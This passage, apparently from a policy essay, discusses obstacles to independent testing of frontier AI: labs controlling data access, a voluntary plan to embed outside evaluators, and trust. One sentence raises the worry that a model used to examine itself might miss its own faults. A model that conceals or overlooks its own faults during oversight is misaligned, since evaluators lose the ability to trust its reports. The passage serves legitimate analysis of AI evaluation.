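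Agents can't analyse data that a lab refuses to share either. METR could do its work because Anthropic agreed to it, and Anthropic then decided which evidence the public could see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since set out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. This would help a lot if it happens, but the plan is voluntary.

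The last problem is trust, because a tester who uses Claude to examine Claude has to worry that the model will miss its own faults, or that Anthropic can see which tests she is preparing. The institute could avoid some of these risks by running models with public weights on government supercomputers. Those models would be less capable than the labs' best, and many of the strongest public ones come from Chinese companies, so the institute would have to check them carefully before using them for sensitive work.
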